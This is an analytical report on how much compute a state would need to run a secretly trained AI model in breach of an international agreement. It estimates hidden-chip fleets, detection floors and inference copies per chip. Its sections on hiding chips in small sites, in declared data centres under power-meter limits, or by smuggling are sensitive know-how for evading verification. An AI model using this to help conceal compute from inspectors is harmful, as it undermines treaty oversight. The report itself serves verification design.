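# How much inference compute a state needs to exploit a secretly trained AI model

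## Why a powerful model may be of little use without chips to run it

Training an AI model and running it both take large numbers of specialised chips. In training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to produce something, such as an answer, a computer program or a plan. A developer pays to train a model once, but inference costs money on every use, and the bill grows with the number of users and with how long the model runs on each task.

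Governments that want to control advanced AI have mostly focused on restricting training. Far fewer people have studied what a state could do with a model it had secretly trained in violation of those restrictions. That depends heavily on how much compute the state has to run the model.

States could agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and drafts of such a deal exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines limits on AI development with chip tracking, and in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds that they largely rely on controlling hardware, by requiring any set of chips big enough to break the rules to be somewhere inspectors can monitor it.

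Suppose one signatory has a covert model, which it trained or obtained in breach of the agreement and keeps secret. The weights are a computer file, so they are easy to copy and hide. Running them is harder, because the state's large data centres are declared, meaning it has reported them to the other parties and opened them to their checks. The state can run the covert model only on its hidden fleet, which is all the chips it can use without inspectors knowing, whether they sit in a secret site or do unreported work inside a declared one.

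Estimating how much that fleet could do requires a few units. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. Each token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP. Chips differ in how many FLOP they can perform per second, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 is a data-centre chip that peaks at roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. Many copies can share a chip, or a group of chips if the model is too big to fit on one.

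*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats weights as a non-rival good because, once they exist, any number of copies can use them without leaving less for anyone else. But chips are rival, so when a team of hackers uses an hour of chip time, the weapons laboratory cannot use it.

A shortage of chips matters only when chips are the binding constraint, meaning the input that must increase for the result to improve. If each chip runs ten copies of a model, a round number chosen for illustration, a fleet of 100 chips runs 1,000 copies and a fleet of 100,000 chips runs a million. Suppose the task is to find a flaw in one piece of software, and 300 copies are enough to try every promising approach. Both fleets then do equally well, because the quality of the model is the binding constraint, and the larger fleet's extra 99,900 chips add nothing. If the task is instead the office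 work of five million people, and each copy does the work of one person, the small fleet covers 0.02 per cent of it and the large one 20 per cent. Chips are then the binding constraint for both fleets, and a second set of weights would not help either one do more.

### Why the rules aim at training

The best-known AI rules are based on how much computing was used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required reports on tightly networked clusters in a single data centre with a capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second, which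 is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump has revoked the order, but the EU threshold is in force.

The reasons for choosing training were practical. Data, algorithms and finished models cost almost nothing to copy, while AI chips are physical objects that very few firms can make and that draw a lot of power in one place. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They also considered whether regulators could simply police harmful use, as they do with most products, but thought regulators would miss too much of it. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so nobody can reliably find every computer that runs one, and thieves can steal weights that the developer never published. Harm can also continue after a model stops running. For example, if it has designed a pathogen, the design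 can still spread.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for enforcing a rule on training. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The plan has three parts. First, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Second, the chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights, so that inspectors can check whether the training it describes would have produced the snapshot. Third, governments track chips from the factory onwards to keep a directory of who owns each one.

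Inspectors then need to look at only a sample. If $q$ is the share of a state's chips that took part in an illegal run, and $p$ is the chance of catching the run that inspectors want, the number of chips they must sample in one round is

$$s = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

provided every chip in the run kept a snapshot. For a run on 1 per cent of the state's chips and a 90 per cent chance of catching it, that comes to about 230 chips. Shavit also tested the obvious dodge, which is to train on fewer chips for longer. It barely helps, because a longer run sits through more rounds of inspection: even a run a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

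This works because a large training run needs many chips, whereas inference can use very few. If a state ran a covert model on fifty chips out of a declared million, the same formula would require about 46,000 samples in a round, and a chip missing from the directory would never be sampled. Shavit concedes that once someone has produced a model in breach of the rules, they can copy its weights undetectably and run it on gaming cards, since inference needs much less communication between chips. An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card of the same period. Gaming cards look doubtful for today's largest models, but inference can still run on far less hardware than training. Shavit put the spread of finished models out of scope, partly because enforcement at that level would mean policing people's personal computers, and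 based the plan on the premise that the most dangerous models would continue to need large-scale training.

In late 2024, developers began to get better answers from finished models by letting them work longer on each task, a practice known as inference scaling. Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a model that reasons at length produces more tokens and so needs more computing power. The amount of compute used in training is then no longer a reliable guide to what a model can do. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could break governance based on training-compute thresholds altogether.

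DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a popular example of what inference compute can add. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts its training at about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Some readings of this case overstate the role of inference a little, because more efficient training methods also helped R1 and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects. The case does show that a model near the frontier of its day could fall below the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU, US and UK instruments and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

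The share of the world's AI computing that goes to inference is uncertain. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts training at nearly 70 per cent of AI data-centre capacity in the recent past. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) repeats a reported ratio of one part training to four parts inference, and Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90 per cent of its cloud workload. These figures may not conflict, since a cloud company's workload differs from an AI laboratory's, but none is reliable enough to build on. The two works that look ahead both forecast a growing share for inference.

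Inference scaling both hurts and helps the cheating state. If the covert model needs long reasoning to perform well, each copy uses more of the state's hidden chips, so the state can run fewer copies. But a state that cares about only a few problems can use all of its hidden chips on those.

### Two claims about a small fleet

One argument, made most clearly in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that a powerful model gives a state little strategic advantage without a large fleet of chips to run it. The paper treats AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends directly on a country's computing capacity. The United States had roughly ten times China's capacity at the time, so with models of similar quality it could put proportionally more of these employees to work in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research.

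RAND was comparing two countries' entire stocks of chips. A state with a covert model is much worse off, because only its hidden chips count. If its hidden fleet is one thousandth the size of a rival's open one, and each copy of either side's model needs the same amount of compute, the state can run one thousandth as many copies. Its model would have to be extraordinarily good to make up for that in any work where output rises with the number of copies. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post by Banerjee, argues similarly that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips.

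The scale argument is weaker, though, if the state still has the chips it used to train its covert model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s take about nine and a half months to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, and all 10,000 are free for inference when the run ends. The argument fits best where the state never had a training fleet, because it stole the weights, or no longer has one, because it finished training before the agreement began and then handed over most of its chips. It also fits a state that hid one training run in a declared data centre and does not dare try again.

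The few-copies argument starts from the kinds of harm that worried Sastry and colleagues. Some results only need to be produced once. A working design for a pathogen, or a way into software that a rival's armed forces depend on, is a file that people can copy, so the state needs hardly any more inference once it has produced one. On this view, a few copies of the model working on the right problems are enough, and the number of virtual employees a state can run doesn't measure the danger. Banerjee, who argues on both sides here, lists weapons development and mass surveillance among the uses of a stolen model. Surveillance doesn't fit the few-copies argument well, since watching a whole population seems to require a very large number of copies.

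Banerjee's more interesting case is AI research. If OpenAI had an unreleased model that made its research five times faster, he says, a state that stole it could speed up its own research fivefold and overtake the leaders. But he overlooks that OpenAI's speed-up depends on its chips as well as the model. A state with a hundredth of the chips would get a smaller gain, which might be close to fivefold or close to nothing, depending on how much running more copies of the model speeds up research and how many chips the experiments themselves use.

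The two arguments conflict less than their supporters tend to assume. RAND writes about a national economy, while Sastry and colleagues wrote about pathogens and computer viruses, and both can be right about their own cases. The main dispute is over the uses in between, such as automated research and long cyber campaigns, where a thousand copies of the model achieve something and a million might achieve much more.

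### From hidden chips to strategic effect

An estimate of what the cheating state could do has to answer five questions, roughly in this order.

1. How many chips could it hide? What matters here is the detection floor, the fleet size below which inspectors and intelligence services cannot be confident of finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones.
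2. How many copies would those chips run? This depends on the size of the model and on how many tokens each task takes.
3. How many copies does each use need? The answer for one hard problem may differ from the answer for a national economy by many orders of magnitude.
4. How do the numbers change over time? Falling costs let the same chips run more copies. Meanwhile other states' AI improves as well, and a given number of copies buys less of an advantage.
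5. What should inspectors verify? If only large fleets matter, they can concentrate on finding large fleets. If a few dozen chips are enough, hardly any check on the running of models will catch the state in time, and preventing the training or theft becomes nearly everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) already covers rules on deployment as well as development, though *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that counting inference is more intrusive, because inspectors have to learn something about what the chips are doing.

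Errors in these estimates multiply. If the estimates of hidden chips and of copies per chip are each three times too high, the estimated number of copies is nine times too high. So if a use needs half the copies a state is estimated to be able to run, it is unclear whether the state could run enough. The estimate supports firm conclusions only when the number of copies available and the number needed differ by a factor of about a hundred.

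## Estimating how many chips a state could hide

A state could hide at least a few thousand chips and at most roughly a million. The upper limit comes from chip accounting, because a state can't hide more chips than it can obtain without leaving a record of where they went. The lower limit comes from detection, because small sites look so much like other buildings that a state could run one with little fear of discovery. Most of the work in making an estimate is deciding where a realistic fleet would fall between these limits.

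### Counting chips

AI chips are fairly easy to count at the factory because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has matched 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace most of these too. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

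A million chips is too high an estimate for almost any state. Most untraced chips presumably belong to start-ups, universities and small cloud companies that never published what they bought, and no single government could gather them all.

But it isn't a true maximum either, because we can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has confirmed the location of only 15 per cent of the stock, because it looked only for very large sites. The records can also be wrong about chips with a known owner. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. A state with its own chip factories could also under-report their output.

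Chips that went missing in this way are the subject of Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many entered China in breach of American export controls. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. (It also implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, so the "chips" in the count of 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents as well.)

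Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by a guess at how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

The weakest part of Epoch's estimate is the share of smuggling it assumes comes to light. It puts this at about a quarter, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 does not independently support Epoch's, because ChinaTalk extended a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch used the same think tank's method for its second route.

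Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for around 250,000 of the 300,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. A single dishonest supplier can therefore divert 100,000 or more, but schemes of that size also attract investigators. Small purchases are safer. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes how Chinese universities and research institutions bought restricted chips inside large mixed orders, where American regulators are less likely to notice them. But C4ADS found only 56 such chips in six and a half months of contracts, so a state that relied on such purchases would have to make a very large number of them.

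Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many buyers probably run them in ordinary commercial data centres, where treaty inspectors could count them. They are still the best candidates for a hidden fleet because they seem to be missing from the public records. Epoch's figures imply that China legally obtained or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the 1.12 million that the world count attributes to it. The smuggled chips would then be additional to China's total, perhaps counted under unknown owners or under the companies that passed them on.

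### How much of the world's compute could go missing

In its *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that by the time the deal starts, China could have acquired between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval, with a median of roughly 0.5 per cent) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that a competent Chinese government begins to divert chips a year before the deal starts. It also assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently, because the scenario is a recommendation and not a forecast.

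Other figures from the project seem inconsistent with this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a minor contributor to the scenario, reports that the project expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most sit in data centres too big to hide and manufacturers' customer records lead to the rest. The post concludes that the United States could be confident of knowing where at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are.

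That last step changes which total the percentage is taken of. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, China has about 2 million. (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports 2.7 million, but this includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, which they could hardly hide.) 1.5 per cent of China's 2 million is 30,000, while 0.5 per cent of the world's 20 million is 100,000.

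The two figures are consistent if the untraceable 1.5 per cent refers to the whole world's chips and a cheating China ends up with about a third of those untraceable chips. In that case Astral Codex Ten is too optimistic about China, because missing chips would be concentrated in the country trying to hide them, and 100,000 chips is about 5 per cent of China's stock.

In one branch of the scenario, the covert effort has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That share, 0.25 per cent, is well inside the project's range. Whether the share is 0.25 or 0.5 per cent matters much less than the tenfold growth in the world's stock, since 0.5 per cent is 100,000 H100-equivalents today and would be a million in 2029. The project has also given a median estimate of 1.5 million, which matches 0.5 per cent only if the world has 300 million by then.

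These estimates cover how many chips a state could divert, but it would then have to keep them hidden for years. The 1.5 million figure does not account for later discovery, and in a discussion of the scenario, a person replying on the project's behalf said that a covert project of 500,000 chips would very likely be detected. The percentages come from a handful of forecasters who have no comparable past case to test them on, and the project says its own team disagreed about them, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

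### What a hidden site looks like from outside

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

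Koopmanschap and Barten support this with results from a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that the 10,000 figure depends on a single open-source analysis.

Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws 100 kilowatts, about as much as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of mid-sized businesses.

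All this applies to buildings that nobody has tried to disguise. If the state does try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may do much better than public researchers because they have informants and intercepted messages, and a large site needs builders, engineers and a power supplier, any of whom might talk. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute. If it does, the detection floor could be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents, and outsiders wouldn't know.

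But the floor applies to a single site, and copies of the model working on separate tasks can run in separate buildings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to hide a training operation spread across many sites. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to advanced AI.) Scattered inference should be harder to find, because the sites need little contact with each other.

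Splitting the fleet has a cost too. If inspectors have a chance $d$ of finding any one site, and the sites are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them stay hidden is

$$P = (1-d)^n$$

Suppose each site holds 1,000 H100-equivalents and carries a 5 per cent risk of discovery. Ten sites then have a 60 per cent chance of all staying hidden, but a hundred sites have less than 1 per cent. To have an even chance of hiding all hundred, the state would have to keep the risk at each one below 0.7 per cent. Splitting therefore works well for a fleet of 10,000 and badly for one of 100,000. These figures assume the sites are independent, but in practice the same officials and suppliers would know about several.

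A state could also hide chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined a seabed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and found that power and cooling were manageable, but maintenance was the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run about every three hours, and many such faults need a technician on site. Inference would suffer less, because a fault stops only the copies on the affected machines. A finished site would be hard to see by satellite, but building one takes specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, of which there are about 60 in the world. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to use a mine or a disguised factory.

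### Unreported work inside declared data centres

The state could also run the covert model in a declared data centre, using capacity left free by the ordinary commercial workload that the operator reports. This requires no secret building or smuggled hardware, but it works only if the inspectors' measurements can't rule out the extra computation.

One proposal is to measure the electricity going into the chips. Every operation uses energy, and the operator can't tamper with a meter that inspectors control. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computing such a meter could miss. Its ratio, β, is the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the meter reading, divided by the most work the machine could do in the same period in its declared number format. A β of 0.1 means that up to a tenth of the machine's capacity could be going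 to hidden work. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work in 8-bit numbers runs up to twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit numbers.

The meter leaves so much room because operations have no fixed energy price. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, a 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work, which can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. The chip's overhead, meaning the power it draws apart from computing, is also uncertain, by about 41 watts. Kimpson and colleagues combine these as

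$$\beta = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})}{r_{\text{hidden}}}+\frac{\Delta P}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,F},\;\;(1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

Here $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity used by declared work, the three $r$ terms are the energy costs per operation, $\Delta P$ is the uncertainty in overhead, $F$ is peak speed in the declared format (312 trillion operations per second), and $\gamma$ is the speed advantage of the hidden format, here 2. The first expression is the energy available for hidden work, and the second is the machine time available. More declared work can mask more hidden energy use, but it leaves less machine time for hidden work. The worst case for inspectors is $h = 0.42$, where both expressions equal 1.16.

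This upper bound assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once. To see how close a cheating operator could come to it in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

The bound falls as inspectors learn more or make stronger assumptions about what the state is hiding. Each row of the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

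| What inspectors know or assume | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on their own chips | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs as much energy as real language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row is the doubtful one, because re-running the work helps only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy the work uses. No method of reading that speed independently is ready for use. If inspectors don't know it, the bound stays at about 1.

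The third row is more reasonable here than it would be for hidden computing in general. The bound of 1.16 assumes that the hidden operations multiply zeros, which uses little energy but produces nothing useful, whereas a covert language model has to do useful computation. Layers from a small language model, running on real text, use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. With that figure in the formula, and no re-running of the declared work, β is about 0.4, which is far better than 1.16 but still leaves room for a lot of hidden computation.

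If China declared 2 million H100-equivalents and each had a β of 0.059, it could hide as much work from power meters as 118,000 of them could do at peak speed. At a β of 0.4, the figure would be 800,000, more than most estimates of what the state could hide in secret buildings. These totals are only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and offer no version of the formula for a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to spread the declared work. Inspectors would also use other checks on what declared chips run, and cheating on millions of chips would involve many staff. Still, if inspectors had only power meters, declared data centres would be a better place to hide the work than secret buildings.

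### Four fleet sizes

The table defines four chip fleets to provide definite numbers for the estimates of each use of a covert model. The power figures assume 1 to 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Koopmanschap and Barten use 1 kilowatt, and Teague and colleagues reach 1.5 to 2 by including the rest of each server and the network. These figures will fall as newer chips do more computing per watt.

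| Hidden fleet (H100-equivalents) | Power | Share of a world stock of 20 million | How a state might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1–2 MW | 0.005% | One building that resembles an office or a hospital |
| 10,000 | 10–20 MW | 0.05% | One disguised site, or ten small ones |
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | 0.5% | Several large disguised sites, or spare capacity in declared ones |
| 500,000 | 500–1,000 MW | 2.5% | Large-scale diversion from a much bigger world stock |

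Almost any state that can buy the chips could assemble a fleet of 1,000, and inspectors should assume that they would miss it. A determined state could probably hide 10,000 as well. A fleet of 100,000 would match the AI Futures Project's median share of today's chip stock, and only a state with a large AI industry could assemble it. That state seems unlikely to keep the fleet secret for several years unless it runs much of the work inside declared data centres.

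A fleet of 500,000 chips would be a quarter of all China's chips today, far outside the project's range, so it is a scenario for the end of the decade, when 500,000 might be 0.25% of the world's stock. Money also limits a state that has to buy everything abroad. The restricted chips that C4ADS found cost about $30,000 each. At that price, 10,000 would cost $300 million and 100,000 would cost $3 billion, not including buildings and power lines.

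## Converting chips into running copies

Each H100-equivalent in a hidden fleet can run between 2 and 20 copies of a large current model. Twenty is realistic for short tasks, or for long tasks on the newest chips, while two is more realistic for long tasks on chips of the H100's generation. A state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could therefore run between 20,000 and 200,000 copies at once. The range is wide because H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, which is often not what limits them when they run a language model.

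### From arithmetic to tokens

To produce a token, a model multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by its weights and adds up the results. Each weight it uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so producing a token takes about $2N$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for a given token. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into many groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

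Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral announced in October 2026, is a good example because its parameter counts are public. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Each token then takes 98 billion FLOP, so an H100 at its 16-bit peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second could process about 10,000 tokens per second. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second (nearly 40 words), the chip would run about 200 copies.

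No operator gets close to 200, partly because models write less efficiently than they read. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass because all the text is already there, but it has to write its answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured both speeds on 96 H100s, using separate machines for reading and writing. The DeepSeek model had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Each reading chip processed about 6,500 tokens a second, and each writing chip produced about 2,800.

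### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

To write a token, a chip has to fetch the active weights from its memory, and an H100 can fetch only 3.35 terabytes a second. If each of Large 4's weights takes up one byte (8 bits), writing one token requires fetching 49 gigabytes. When a copy runs alone, each H100 therefore contributes enough memory bandwidth for 68 tokens a second. That supports little more than one copy, although the chip can do enough arithmetic for 200 copies.

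Operators get around this by batching, or fetching the weights once and using them to compute the next token for many copies. With a model that uses all its weights for every token, an H100 working in 8-bit numbers needs a batch of about 300 copies before arithmetic becomes the limit. Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why, using a DeepSeek model of the same size. One token uses 37 billion parameters, but the tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chips fetch nearly all 671 billion. Large 4 has 21 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it would need a batch of more than 6,000 copies across a group of chips.

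Each copy in the batch also needs its own memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The published dimensions of DeepSeek's V3 imply about 70 kilobytes per token, so a copy that has processed 5,000 tokens needs a third of a gigabyte, and one that has processed 88,000 needs 6 gigabytes. A chip with 20 gigabytes free could hold nearly 60 copies at 5,000 tokens each, but only 3 at 88,000.

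Newer designs shrink the cache. Nvidia says DeepSeek's V4 models use 90 per cent less cache memory and 73 per cent fewer FLOP per token than V3.2. V4-Pro, the larger of them, has more active parameters than V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion), so the FLOP saving must come from how it handles earlier text, which the $2N$ formula leaves out. The formula underestimates the compute needed for very long texts, though it works well for short ones.

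Counting in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how many tokens a fleet could generate. The H20, which Nvidia designed to meet American export rules for China, has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has slightly more memory and reads weights from it faster. This makes it decent for generating tokens, though poor for training. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running that 1.6-trillion-parameter model on H20s. A fleet of H20s equal to 1,000 H100-equivalents would contain more than 6,000 chips. It could generate more tokens than 1,000 H100s, although it would process long prompts no faster and would use much more power.

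### The smallest set-up that can hold the model

A fleet also needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. At 8 bits per weight, Large 4 takes up 1,050 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so the weights need at least 14 chips. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the practical minimum is 16, which leaves 230 gigabytes for the copies' caches.

Compressing a model reduces the minimum hardware needed to run it. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the 4-bit version at about 610 gigabytes and reports that Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s, which are newer Nvidia chips with more memory. A server of eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes, could barely hold it. Mistral's previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, fits more comfortably. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists one server of H100s or older A100s as enough at 4 bits. Unsloth has compressed Large 4 to between 233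 and 378 gigabytes, small enough for an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, but Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses.

A state needs very few chips to run its covert model at all, but many more to run it efficiently, because large batches take a large group of chips. According to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*, DeepSeek gives 128 chips as the smallest efficient set-up for its V4.1 Flash, half for reading input and half for writing output. If those are Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, they amount to about 300 H100-equivalents, three times as many as fit in the container-sized sites that are hardest to find. V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and a bigger model would presumably need a bigger group. A state that scattered its chips among such containers would run fewer copies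 than if it kept them together.

### What operators have measured

In early 2025 DeepSeek published one day's statistics from its commercial service, which ran V3 and R1, models of the size that LMSYS tested. The service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The service therefore generated about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, counting the chips that only processed input. A server that only generated output produced 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip, according to DeepSeek's *open infra index*.

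If each copy runs at 50 tokens a second, 1,070 tokens a second per chip is enough for about 20 copies, which is the main case in this report. DeepSeek actually gave each user only 20 to 22 tokens a second, so each chip ran about 50 copies, with an average context of only about 5,000 tokens. Copies are easiest to batch when they run slowly and have short contexts.

Running copies faster greatly reduces capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* tested prompts of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000. (The H200 has the H100's arithmetic speed but 141 gigabytes of memory.) SemiAnalysis counts tokens read as well as written, so only a ninth of each total is output. The table shows that ninth for the test's result at 50 tokens a second and for results at two slower speeds from *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison*, assuming that the comparison used the same prompts.

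| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | Tokens read and written per chip per second | Tokens written per chip per second | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2,532 | 281 | 12 |
| 34 | 1,942 | 216 | 6 |
| 50 | 982 | 109 | 2 |

With the same chips, doubling the speed of each copy cuts the number of copies to about a sixth, so a state that can wait for its answers should run its copies slowly.

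At 50 tokens a second per copy, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that each H100 read and wrote 74 tokens a second, a thirteenth of the H200's figure and not enough for even one copy. Memory probably explains much of the gap, since R1's weights at 8 bits don't fit on a server of eight H100s but fit easily on eight H200s. Engineering also matters. LMSYS got far more out of H100s by using 96 of them together, and vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, raised its output on H200s from about 1,500 tokens a second per chip to 2,200 through software improvements alone. A government laboratory without engineers of that quality would probably fall well short of DeepSeek's numbers.

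Most of the uses that worry governments would involve agents, which are copies that work through long tasks in many steps, using tools and rereading their own earlier work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such work now dominates commercial traffic. In the real coding sessions used in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median input was 88,000 tokens, and one in ten exceeded 272,000. DeepSeek's average input in 2025 was about 5,000 tokens.

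The best direct count of agents per chip comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and hardware. The test replays recorded coding sessions, with inputs averaging about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system can no longer maintain a set speed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30 tokens a second, Nvidia reports 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300, one of its newest chips. (Artificial Analysis lists the slowest speed in the test as 20 tokens a second, not 30.) The H200 does badly because it has too little memory to serve many users at once, as SemiAnalysis found with the same model.

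A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Nvidia's result is 23 agents per H100-equivalent. That is close to the main case, and Nvidia's agents handled much longer texts than DeepSeek's service did. Nvidia has an interest in making its old chips look slow, but a customer's figures are just as low. The consultancy Call Center Doctors rented four H200s to run V4.1 Flash on its own mix of coding work. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* reports that the four chips together generated at most about 213 tokens a second, enough for about one copy per chip at 50 tokens a second.

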